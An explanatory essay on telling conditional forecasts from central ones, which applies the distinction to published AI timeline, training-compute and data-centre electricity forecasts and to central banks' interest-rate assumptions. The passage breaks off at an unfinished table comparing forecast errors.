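# Conditional forecasts and central predictions in reports on AI timelines and compute

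## What separates a conditional forecast from a central one

A conditional forecast describes what would happen if a stated path or event came about. A central forecast is the publisher's best estimate of what will happen, allowing for how likely each path is. Budget offices, energy agencies and central banks have published both for decades, and people who forecast when future AI systems will arrive, or how much computing power will be behind them, now do the same. The two look alike on a chart, and often a reader can tell them apart only from the surrounding text.

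A driver sets off at 17:00. The drive takes about 40 minutes if the motorway is clear and about 80 if it jams, so she would arrive at 17:40 or 18:20. She thinks there is a one in four chance that it will be clear. "I'll be there at 17:40 if the motorway is clear" is a conditional forecast. Weighting the two travel times by their chances gives an expected time of 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 80 = 70 minutes, or an arrival at 18:10. A friend deciding when to start cooking needs the expected arrival time. The driver needs the two conditional times to decide whether to pay for a toll road that never jams, because the toll would save her the 40-minute difference if the motorway jammed.

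### The same distinction in probabilities

Let X stand for "the motorway is clear" and Y for "she arrives by six". P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, is the share of clear evenings on which she arrives by six. P(Y) is the share of all evenings on which she does. One equation connects them:

P(Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) + P(Y | not X) · P(not X)

Suppose a driver arrives by six on 95% of evenings when the road is clear and 15% of evenings when it is jammed. If the road is clear on 25% of evenings, her overall probability of arriving by six is P(Y) = 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.35. A friend who hears "95%" but misses the condition that the road is clear overestimates her chance by 60 percentage points, even though what she told him was true.

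Suppose the motorway jams and she arrives at 18:20. The forecast of 17:40 on a clear road is still as good as it was at five, because it rested on the distance, the speed limit and her record on clear evenings, and the jam changed none of these. If two friends had bet on 17:40 and agreed to call the bet off in case of a jam, neither would owe the other anything. Alan Taylor, who sits on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, makes the same argument about the Bank in his speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He describes conditional forecasts as "what-if" exercises that will "justifiably" miss when the assumed path does not come to pass. But the condition protects bad forecasts too. If the road is never clear, her 17:40 could be half an hour out and nobody would find out.

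A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, called its policy rate, to influence borrowing, spending and prices. Inflation two years from now depends partly on what the bank does with that rate in the meantime, so its forecast must assume a path for the rate, as Goodhart noted in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (2009). If the bank assumes a path it does not expect, the forecast is not necessarily the best predictor of what will happen. Economists therefore call it conditional, as Galí explained in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?* (2010). He is willing to call the forecast unconditional when the bank uses the path it expects.

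Galí also worked out, in a standard model of the economy, three ways of bringing about exactly the same path of interest rates, and they gave different forecasts for inflation and output. Similarly, the motorway may be clear because it is a public holiday or because the police have shut the junction where the driver joins it, and she gets to dinner at 17:40 only in the first case. The condition "if growth in computing power slows" also leaves the cause open, and a slowdown caused by a shortage of chips may leave AI research in a different state from one caused by a treaty.

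### Assumed paths, scenarios and baselines

An assumed path, which economists also call a conditioning path, is the course of a variable that a forecast takes as given, such as hourly traffic, an interest rate or the growth of computing power. A scenario combines several such paths with their consequences, all of which must be consistent with one another. For example, a scenario can't include an empty motorway on the evening when 60,000 football supporters drive home. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines scenarios by this internal consistency and adds that they are neither predictions nor forecasts.

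The International Energy Agency (IEA) also presents several scenarios in its yearly outlook, "none of which is a forecast", according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*. In the scenario that counts only policies already in place, world oil demand grows to 113 million barrels a day in 2050. In another, which adds policies that governments have formally put forward but not yet adopted, demand levels off at 102 million around 2030 and then declines slowly. A third starts from a goal, net zero carbon dioxide emissions from energy by 2050, and maps a route to it. A driver does the same when she works out how fast she would have to go to arrive at 17:30, which is useful to know but doesn't predict when she will arrive.

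Publishers that include a disclaimer of this sort sometimes still comment on how likely their scenarios are. On electricity for data centres, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that bottlenecks are making the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. In the notation above, the bottlenecks lower P(X), the probability of such a scenario, but may not change P(Y | X), the probability of Y if that scenario happens anyway.

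A baseline is the forecast against which alternatives are compared. The driver's estimate for her usual route is a baseline, and she can say that stopping for petrol adds eight minutes to it. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) produces a ten-year baseline for Congress, which uses it as a benchmark for proposed legislation. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), this baseline assumes that current laws on taxes and spending will generally remain in place. It would be very unusual for Congress to leave those laws alone for ten years, but that hardly matters for a benchmark, since its purpose is to show what a bill would change.

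A baseline can also be a central forecast. Taylor thinks it should be, because in his account every scenario departs from the central case, either in the model's input data or in the model itself, so an error in the central case spreads to all of them. However, some central banks, including the Bank of England, use "central forecast" for a forecast based on standard assumed paths, whether or not anyone at the bank expects those paths.

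### Median, mode and mean

Even an unconditional forecast has to reduce a range of possible dates to one, which can be the mode, the median or the mean. The mode is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by probability. The three are the same when the distribution is symmetrical and has one peak. Distributions of arrival dates for a technology are rarely symmetrical. They usually have a long tail to the right, because the technology cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late. The probabilities below are invented.

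| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 13% | 48% |
| 2030 | 12% | 60% |
| 2031 | 10% | 70% |
| 2032 | 8% | 78% |
| 2033 | 6% | 84% |
| 2034 | 4% | 88% |
| 2045 (standing for all later years) | 12% | 100% |

The mode is 2028, the median falls in 2030 and the mean is about 2031.5. A forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully say both that 2028 is the most likely year and that the event will probably (65%) come after 2028. The mean depends heavily on the last row. Changing that row's date from 2045 to 2065 moves the mean to almost 2034 but leaves the mode and median unchanged. If part of that row's 12% means "never", there is no mean date, which is a good reason to prefer medians.

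Newspapers compared the most likely year behind AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, with a median the group published later, and reported that the group had changed its mind. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) separates the most likely year (the mode) from the median and adds a third number, the date the group's model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median of the full set of simulations.

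Suppose an evening drive has two stretches, each of which independently takes 20 minutes two times in three and 60 minutes otherwise. The median for each stretch is 20 minutes, and adding the medians gives 40. But both stretches take 20 minutes on only four evenings in nine, which is less than half, so the median for the whole drive is 80 minutes. A forecast that sets every input to its median is therefore still conditional on the inputs taking those values.

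### What AI reports forecast

Some AI reports forecast when AI will reach particular capabilities. The AI Futures Project, for instance, forecasts when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Many such reports have relied on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

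Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anything from one second to 30 hours. Skilled people did most of them against the clock, and for the rest the researchers estimated the time. AI systems then tried each task about eight times. For each system the researchers fitted a curve:

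P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. This measures how long a person takes, and the AI may finish much faster. The horizon also depends on who is timed. On some of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

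From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days. o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take roughly six and a half more doublings, or 3.7 years at that rate, which puts it at the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues give a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 and call the extrapolation naive. They also report a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 alone. At that rate, the same calculation gives late 2027. Each date is a conditional forecast because it assumes a particular pace of doubling.

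Forecasters who work with a model often publish an all-things-considered forecast beside its output, using their own judgement to adjust the model's result. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly beyond Automated Coder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his median at 2030, largely because he suspected the model had errors he had not found.

Other reports project the computing power, chips, money and electricity that go into AI. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that, if current trends continue, the clusters of chips that train leading models would cost over $100 billion by 2030 and could support training runs of about 10^29 FLOP. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000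 years to do that much arithmetic.

For electricity, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* calls more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* has a Base Case of 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 for data centres of every kind, which is a constant draw of about 108 gigawatts if spread evenly over the year. Epoch AI's figure for AI alone is therefore about as large as the IEA's for all data centres, though the gap between the forecasts narrows somewhat because AI capacity need not run at full power all the time. The two also start from different assumptions. Epoch AI works from several estimates and extrapolated trends, while the IEA adds three other cases to its Base Case (Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds) that vary how efficient hardware and software become, how fast people take up AI and how much the energy sector constrains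 it.

### Every forecast assumes something

Almost every forecast depends on assumptions, and Taylor accepts that even a traditional central forecast is somewhat like a scenario. The driver's expected arrival of 18:10, for example, depends on the car starting, but we wouldn't call it a conditional forecast, because the car nearly always starts. Readers therefore learn little from being told that a report makes assumptions. They need to know which ones the author thinks likely and which the author has adopted only for argument.

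CBO adopts its assumption about current law because the rules for the baseline require it, whatever its analysts expect Congress to do. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, by contrast, assumes that exponential growth will continue to 2030 and argues that it likely will. It lists what could most credibly break the trend: tight regulation or a change of mood among investors, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI that takes over much of the research itself. A projection "on current trends" is close to a central forecast if the forecaster thinks the trends will probably hold, but if the forecaster has no view on that, it is only a calculation of what would happen if they did.

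Forecasters are not always clear about which kind of forecast they are making. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project admits that it had not been clear whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if only technology limited progress. Its supplementary materials implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming no such adjustment. They now give dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing at various degrees of slowdown. This condition also applies to their all-things-considered forecasts. A central forecast would also need an estimate of how much governments or companies will slow progress, which can only move the dates later.

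## Finding the conditions in an AI timeline or compute report

Readers usually meet a forecast as a date in a headline or a line on a chart, and have to work back from it to the assumptions. It helps to take one number at a time, since a single report can contain several kinds of forecast, and to ask four things about it:

1. What does the forecast hold fixed?
2. Where do the authors say so: in the headline, in a caption, in an appendix or nowhere?
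3. Do they think the condition is likely to hold?
4. Do they give it a probability?

A reader can find what a forecast holds fixed by listing the ways it could be wrong and checking how the authors handled each. An AI milestone could arrive later than forecast because the technology proves harder than expected, chips run short, investors cut funding or a government intervenes. Authors who widened their range of dates to allow for a chip shortage have not assumed that chips will be plentiful. If they left governments out of the calculation, the forecast is conditional on governments not intervening, whether or not they say so. Phrases such as "assuming", "on current trends" and "in the base case" mark a condition explicitly. "Feasible" and "could" often imply one, because they describe what would be possible if somebody chose to do it.

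Forecasts fall into four classes, depending on the answers. The driver from the previous section, who takes 40 minutes on a clear road and 80 in a jam, could give a forecast of any class.

| Class | What the authors have done | The driver's version |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | Weighed the possible paths by how likely they are | "I expect to arrive at about 18:10" |
| Conditional forecast with a likely condition | Assumed a path and indicated that they expect it | "18:10, provided the car starts" |
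| Conditional forecast for argument's sake | Assumed a path without claiming that it is likely | "17:40 if the motorway is clear" |
| Undeclared | Left the reader unable to tell | "17:40" |

When authors state a condition clearly but don't comment on whether it will hold, their forecasts belong with those made for argument's sake, because they have given no reason to expect that it will.

If the wording doesn't show whether a forecast is central or conditional, a reader can treat it as a bet that the milestone will arrive by the forecast date. If a government then halts AI research next year and the milestone doesn't arrive, a forecaster who made a central prediction loses the bet, while one who assumed no such halt gets the stake back. If it's unclear which of these should happen, the forecast is undeclared.

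### The AI Futures Project's dates for Automated Coder

Forecasters can fail to say whether a forecast is conditional without meaning to hide anything. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. The sentences announcing these dates contain no condition. Four months later, the group admitted that its forecasters had not all made the same assumption about slowdowns, and explained that they "hadn't thought much about this". Even a careful reader of the April update could not have determined whether its dates were conditional.

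This also makes the dates hard to compare. By August, Kokotajlo's median had moved to November 2027, about seven months earlier than his April date. If the April date already assumed that nobody would slow AI down, the whole change reflects evidence and modelling. If it allowed for a slowdown, part of the change comes from dropping that allowance.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for Automated Coder, all on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible:

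| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The condition appears in brackets in the sentence above the chart, with an explanation in an appendix. The label on the chart describes the forecasts only as "all-things-considered", so anyone who copies the chart into a slide keeps a label that suggests a central forecast and loses the condition. The one-line summary at the top of the post, which says the group's timelines have become slightly shorter, also omits the condition.

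Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of good training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and lowered these to 60% and 80%. He worried, among other things, that AI systems might become technically skilled faster than they become trustworthy, so that companies could not hand over the work. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier. None of the adjustments they list is for regulation, a treaty or a company's decision to hold back. Lifland's 10% chance that Automated Coder comes after October 2070, or never, therefore means that it could take that long even if everybody went as fast as they could.

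The same post contains a date with a further condition. The group's simplest model uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and at 20 when Automated Coder arrives, and he assumes the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the arrival of Automated Coder in May 2028.

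The May 2028 date assumes a constant doubling time. Staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. The forecasters regard steady exponential growth as a reasonable default, although in their full model growth speeds up as Automated Coder approaches. The May 2028 date therefore depends on a trend they roughly believe in and on there being no slowdowns, a condition for which they give no probability. Someone who checks only the trend would class the date as a forecast with a likely condition and miss the second condition.

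The group also compares real events with its scenario AI 2027, and estimates that they have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. These conditions are easy to find because each date is stated with the pace it assumes.

### Is the fastest feasible course the right thing to forecast?

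The group considers the conditional forecast more informative, and there are good reasons to agree. Suppose two forecasters both give a 40% chance of some milestone by the end of 2029. One thinks it 80% likely if nobody slows AI down, but sees a 50% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The other thinks it 40% likely and expects no slowdown. They publish the same number but disagree about both the technology and the chance of a slowdown. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know which of them is right about the technology, and it can't tell from the 40%.

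A forecast that leaves out policy also provides a baseline for measuring the effects of policies, as CBO's does for tax bills. Such a baseline is useful to the AI Futures Project, which publishes proposals for slowing AI and has rebuilt part of its model to estimate the effects of limits on computing power. Its members also know more about AI than about the odds of a treaty, about which a reader may know more than they do.

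A central forecast can also be circular. If the group's warnings helped bring about restrictions, the group would have to move its central forecast later because people had believed it, but it would not need to change a forecast that assumed no restrictions.

But a student choosing a degree, or a pension fund, wants to know when the milestone will actually arrive, given whatever restrictions are imposed. The August update doesn't give that date. They can estimate it from their own probability of a slowdown and a guess at the dates that would follow, but most people who see "November 2027" won't. They can at least treat the conditional median as a lower bound.

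The condition is also difficult to define precisely. A company that holds a model back for safety tests, or pauses its own training, is no longer going as fast as is technically feasible. If a few weeks' delay counts, the condition fails in almost any realistic future, so the forecast can almost never be proved wrong. The group's own example is narrower: no government steps in to slow AI down. Under that reading, the condition might still hold even if every company voluntarily paused. The two readings give very different chances that the condition will hold, so it matters which one the forecasters meant.

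They give a good reason for publishing the conditional forecast, but it doesn't explain why they publish only that. A rough probability of a serious slowdown, printed beside the conditional dates, would have helped the pension fund, and the government could still have used the dates. The probability would have been a guess, but several of the technical inputs are guesses too.

### The November 2026 update

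The group published again in November because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group infers that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

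*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a different milestone from August's, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive during 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Lifland's August forecast of January 2030 was for Automated Coder, an easier milestone, so comparing it directly with his November forecast of 2027 would understate how much his view changed.

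The update's full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress becomes much faster than before. The title states no condition, and neither does the subtitle, "Our timelines have shortened", which Lifland and colleagues added within hours. The condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", appears in brackets in the third paragraph. The forecasts before and after it are in bold, but the condition is in ordinary type.

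This wording is better than August's because a two-week delay isn't "substantial" and an accidental chip shortage isn't "deliberate", so neither voids the forecast. The forecast dates therefore have to allow for accidental shortages.

Do the authors expect the condition to hold? The title suggests that they do. In the next paragraph, however, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make the condition false. One can work out how likely the condition would have to be for the title to be true as a central forecast. Suppose "probably" means a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and suppose the chance with one is 10%. If p is the probability of no slowdown, the overall chance is

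0.7p + 0.1(1 − p)

which exceeds one half only if p is more than two thirds. If "probably" means 55%, p has to be almost 90%. Someone can think a pause necessary and also think it has only a one in ten chance of happening, so the title and the appeal don't contradict each other. But a reader needs the authors' value of p to know whether the title is a prediction or a warning.

The authors arrived at 2027 by several methods, and each date rests on a condition of its own.

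| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | What the method holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The pace of progress, with no further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | Exponential growth; staff judge their own speed-up correctly |
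| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The recent trend, again with no further speed-up |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on a capability index | December or July 2027 | For December, that staff reports are accurate; for July, that automation hardly mattered a year earlier |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | AI progress can feed on itself without more computing power |
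| The group's full model, filtered to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 | AI had already multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November 2026 |

The February date is conditional in a different sense from the rest. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. This assumption is about the present, so a better measurement could confirm or refute it, whereas whether anyone slows AI down depends on what people decide next year. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth between May and November than the model usually produces when only the November figure is required. Reports of this kind often use "conditioned" for both kinds of assumption, so it helps to check whether a condition concerns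 an uncertain measurement or a decision not yet made.

Critics can find conditions that the forecasters did not state. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments probably drove part of the acceleration at Anthropic. If he is right, extending the recent trend also assumes that this computing power keeps growing. He also objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Getting from automated AI research to an AI that beats experts in every field may depend on data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect.

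Tadepalli summarizes the November update as "they predict superintelligence in 2027", which omits both the condition about a slowdown and the range of 35% to 65%. The missing condition hardly affects his own argument, because he disputes what the technology will do even if nobody slows it down. But a reader who knows the update only through his summary will take it for a central forecast.

### A survey that tells its respondents what to assume

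A condition can also be part of a survey question. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The abstract repeats the condition before these dates, so readers can find it without looking up the questionnaire.

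The condition matters more for later dates. If each year brings a 1% chance of a disruption large enough to break the condition, such as a world war, the condition has a 96% chance of holding for four years and a 79% chance of holding for the 24 years to 2047. In that case, the reader can more or less ignore the condition for the 2027 figure, but the 2047 figure leaves out about a fifth of the possible futures.

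It is also unclear whether a law restricting AI training would count as a major negative disruption of science. One respondent may have excluded such laws from the forecast, as the AI Futures Project does. Another may have reasoned that the rest of science would carry on, and so given a later date to allow for such laws. The combined 50% date would then mix conditional forecasts with something closer to central ones. Under the procedure above, that date is a forecast for argument's sake, because the published dates come with no estimate of how likely the condition is. The label makes the forecast sound more far-fetched than it is, since most people would expect science to carry on next year.

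The question also told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. This instruction defines the event and assumes nothing about the world, although it looks like a condition. If machines can do the work in 2047 and no employer buys one, the event has still happened. Definitions can move a date further than conditions do. When the survey asked instead when all occupations would become fully automatable, the combined 50% date was 2116, 69 years later, even though a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job.

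### Named cases for electricity

The IEA's report *Energy demand from AI* makes its conditions visible by giving each set of assumptions a name. The Base Case figure of 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 compares with about 415 in 2024 and rises to around 1,200 in 2035. For 2035 the agency also gives three alternatives:

- In the Lift-Off Case, people take up AI faster and the energy sector puts fewer obstacles in the way. Data centres use more than 1,700 terawatt-hours.
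- In the High Efficiency Case, hardware and software do the same work with less electricity, and the total is about 970.
- In the Headwinds Case, slower take-up and tighter bottlenecks hold it to about 700.

The Lift-Off figure is almost two and a half times the Headwinds figure, and the Base Case figure of 1,200 lies midway between them. The agency attaches no probability to any of the four cases, so the Base Case is not necessarily the most likely, and the outcome could fall outside the range between Headwinds and Lift-Off. Someone who thinks that power stations and grid connections will take longer than planned has no reason to treat 1,200 as a central estimate.

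The three alternatives are forecasts for argument's sake. The Base Case is harder to classify. Its name suggests only a reference point, but in the press release for its 2025 report the agency wrote that demand "is set to" more than double by 2030, to around 945 terawatt-hours, in a sentence that does not mention a case. That wording suggests the agency expects the increase, so the Base Case counts as a conditional forecast with a likely condition, although the agency does not say how likely.

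*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA's later review, reports bottlenecks that make growth like that in the Lift-Off case less likely in the next few years. The bottlenecks matter less for the 1,700 terawatt-hour figure, which is for 2035, because they may have eased by then.

### What Epoch AI thinks feasible and what it expects

In Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays inside very large clusters of chips would limit the size of a training run by 2030. Power was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and they concluded that a run of that size would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. They added that whether anyone would attempt one depended on companies' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

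"Likely" here refers to whether the training run will be feasible, not whether it will happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the run will be feasible and, if it is, a 50% chance that somebody pays for it. The chance that it happens is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A newspaper that left out the word "feasible" could report that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is "likely by 2030", even though in this example it probably won't happen.

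Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* gives a lower figure, 10^29 FLOP, but makes a stronger claim. The figure takes into account companies' willingness to pay as well as their ability to build, because Epoch AI argues that present growth will probably continue. The forecast is therefore conditional on that growth continuing, which Epoch AI considers likely.

Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the factor of two between Epoch AI's figures amounts to only six months' growth. But if investors lost interest and the largest training run of 2030 used only 10^28 FLOP, the expectation of continued growth would be wrong, though the estimate of what was feasible could still be correct.

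### The conditions side by side

The table lists each number with its main condition. None of them is an outright central forecast.

| Forecast | Main condition | Where the authors state it | Do they think it likely, and do they give a probability? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026: Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | Unsettled among the forecasters | Not beside the dates | Unclear; no probability | Undeclared |
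| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: Automated Coder in November 2027, January 2029 or January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | In brackets above the chart; appendix | They don't say; no probability | For argument's sake |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, simple model: Automated Coder in May 2028 | Uplift above 1 doubles every five months | Beside the model | Roughly; no probability | Likely condition, but also inherits the condition in the row above |
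| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | In brackets in the text; not in the title | The title implies it, though they call for a pause; no probability in the title or summary | For argument's sake, under a title that reads as central |
| AI Impacts survey: machines able to do every task by 2047 (50% chance) | Science continues without major disruption | In the question and the abstract | No estimate; no probability | For argument's sake, though the condition is mild |
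| IEA Base Case: 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 | The case's assumptions about efficiency, take-up and energy supply | In the name of the case; missing from a key sentence of the press release | Implied; no probability | Likely condition |
| IEA's other cases: 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours in 2035 | Faster or slower take-up, better efficiency, looser or tighter bottlenecks | In the names of the cases | No claim for 2035; no probability | For argument's sake |
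| Epoch AI, 2024: training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030 | For the run to happen, companies must choose to pay for it | Beside the figure | They leave it open; no probability | For argument's sake, if read as a forecast of the run |
| Epoch AI, *What will AI look like in 2030?*: about 10^29 FLOP | Present growth continues | Beside the figure | Yes; "likely", without a number | Likely condition |

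## How central banks choose the path a forecast assumes

To forecast inflation, a central bank has to assume a path for the interest rate it sets. If it assumes the path it intends to follow, it reveals its plans, but any other path makes the forecast describe a future the bank doesn't intend to bring about. Central banks have tried three solutions: assuming the rate stays at its current level, taking the path from prices in financial markets, and publishing the path the bank itself expects.

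Suppose a central bank's interest rate is 4.5% and its inflation target is 2%. Its economists think that inflation will be on target in three years if the rate averages 3.5% until then, and that each percentage point added to that average would lower inflation by half a point. Market prices imply an average of 4%. These numbers are invented.

| Assumed path | Average rate over three years | Forecast inflation in year three |
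|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Market prices | 4.0% | 1.75% |
| The bank's own expectation | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The bank could publish any of these inflation figures without changing its view of the economy. If one bank forecasts 1.5% and another forecasts 2%, the difference may come entirely from their assumptions.

### Holding the rate constant

In the 1990s the Bank of England began its forecasts with wording such as "If official interest rates were to remain unchanged", quoted in The Independent's *Bank suddenly sanguine on inflation prospects*. The government still set the rate then, and the Bank only advised. A constant-rate forecast suits an adviser because it shows what would happen if the government left the rate alone. Wallace's *Lift rates or risk inflation target* reported that when one such forecast showed inflation still above 2.5% after two years, the Bank's chief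 economist, Mervyn King, said that the policy advice "springs naturally from that".

In 1997 the Bank's new Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) took over the decision and kept the assumption, so it was now forecasting what would happen if it left the rate unchanged. Such a forecast is simple and commits the MPC to nothing. If it shows inflation off target, everyone can see which way the rate has to move, but, as Hampton (2002) pointed out in *The role of the Reserve Bank's macro-model*, they can't see how far.

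Hampton worked at the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which had dropped the constant-rate assumption in 1997, and he thought the assumption made forecasts inconsistent. A bank with an inflation target would change its interest rate if inflation moved away from the target, and wages and other inputs to the forecast already reflect people's belief that it will. Holding the rate constant also lets real borrowing costs change with inflation. At an interest rate of 4% and inflation of 2%, borrowers pay 2% in real terms. If inflation rises to 3%, they pay only 1%, so they borrow and spend more, which pushes inflation up again. Over a long enough horizon, forecast inflation moves further and further from the target. Hampton suspected that constant-rate forecasts often showed inflation near target only because they stopped after two years.

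In its *Inflation Report* (2004), the Bank of England mechanically extended its February 2004 forecast into a third year. By then, forecast inflation was climbing steeply if the interest rate stayed at 4%, but settled around the target if rates rose as investors expected.

### Taking the path from market prices

Since 1998 the MPC had published a second forecast that assumed market interest rates, and in August 2004 it made this the main one. Government bond prices imply a rate for each future quarter, and the Bank printed these rates in a table, from 4.6% in the third quarter of 2004 to 5.2% three years later. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, also moved from assuming a constant rate to using market rates. Rosenberg explained in *Riksbank to introduce own path for the repo rate* that market expectations usually gave a much more realistic forecast of the Riksbank's policy rate than a constant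 rate did.

A more realistic path can still be wrong. The Bank of England called the path "a simple benchmark assumption" and saw a high probability that rates would not follow it. A forecast that assumes this path is what the previous section called a forecast for argument's sake.

Readers can still infer the bank's intentions from a forecast based on the market path. In the invented example, the forecast of 1.75% means that the bank considers the path too high, because inflation would end up below target. The bank will probably set rates lower than investors have assumed, by about half a point on average. Inflation above target at the end of the forecast would suggest rates higher than investors have assumed. Taylor (2025) described this as the way the MPC had historically communicated its view, and thought it roundabout.

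It is also easy to misread. In August 2014, investors took the Bank's new report to mean that rate rises would come later. Ward (2014), in *UK Inflation Report confirms hawkish shift since May*, inferred from the forecasts in the same report that the committee now thought more tightening was needed than before.

The signal also disappears once investors act on it. If they understand the 1.75% and lower their expectations to 3.5%, the next forecast will show inflation at 2% even though the bank has changed nothing. The forecast depends on the market path, which depends on how investors read the forecast. Taylor calls this a "fixed-point problem".

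### Taylor's criticism of the market curve

Taylor returned to the subject in June 2026, two months after the Bank published scenarios without a central forecast. He thinks the Bank should reconsider whether to use the market curve at all, partly because it has been such a poor predictor of interest rates. For years after the 2008 financial crisis, investors wrongly expected rates to return quickly to their old level. When they accepted that rates would stay low, inflation surged and central banks raised rates rapidly.

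The evidence for this comes from Taylor, Brandt and Dotta (2025), "Does r*, predict policy rates?". They used British and American data from 1972 to 2025 to predict the policy rate three years ahead. Their model-based predictor was an estimate of the neutral rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Their market-based predictor was the rate that government bond prices implied for ten years ahead. They corrected each predictor for its average past error.

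| Typical error three years ahead (root mean square) | Market-based | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
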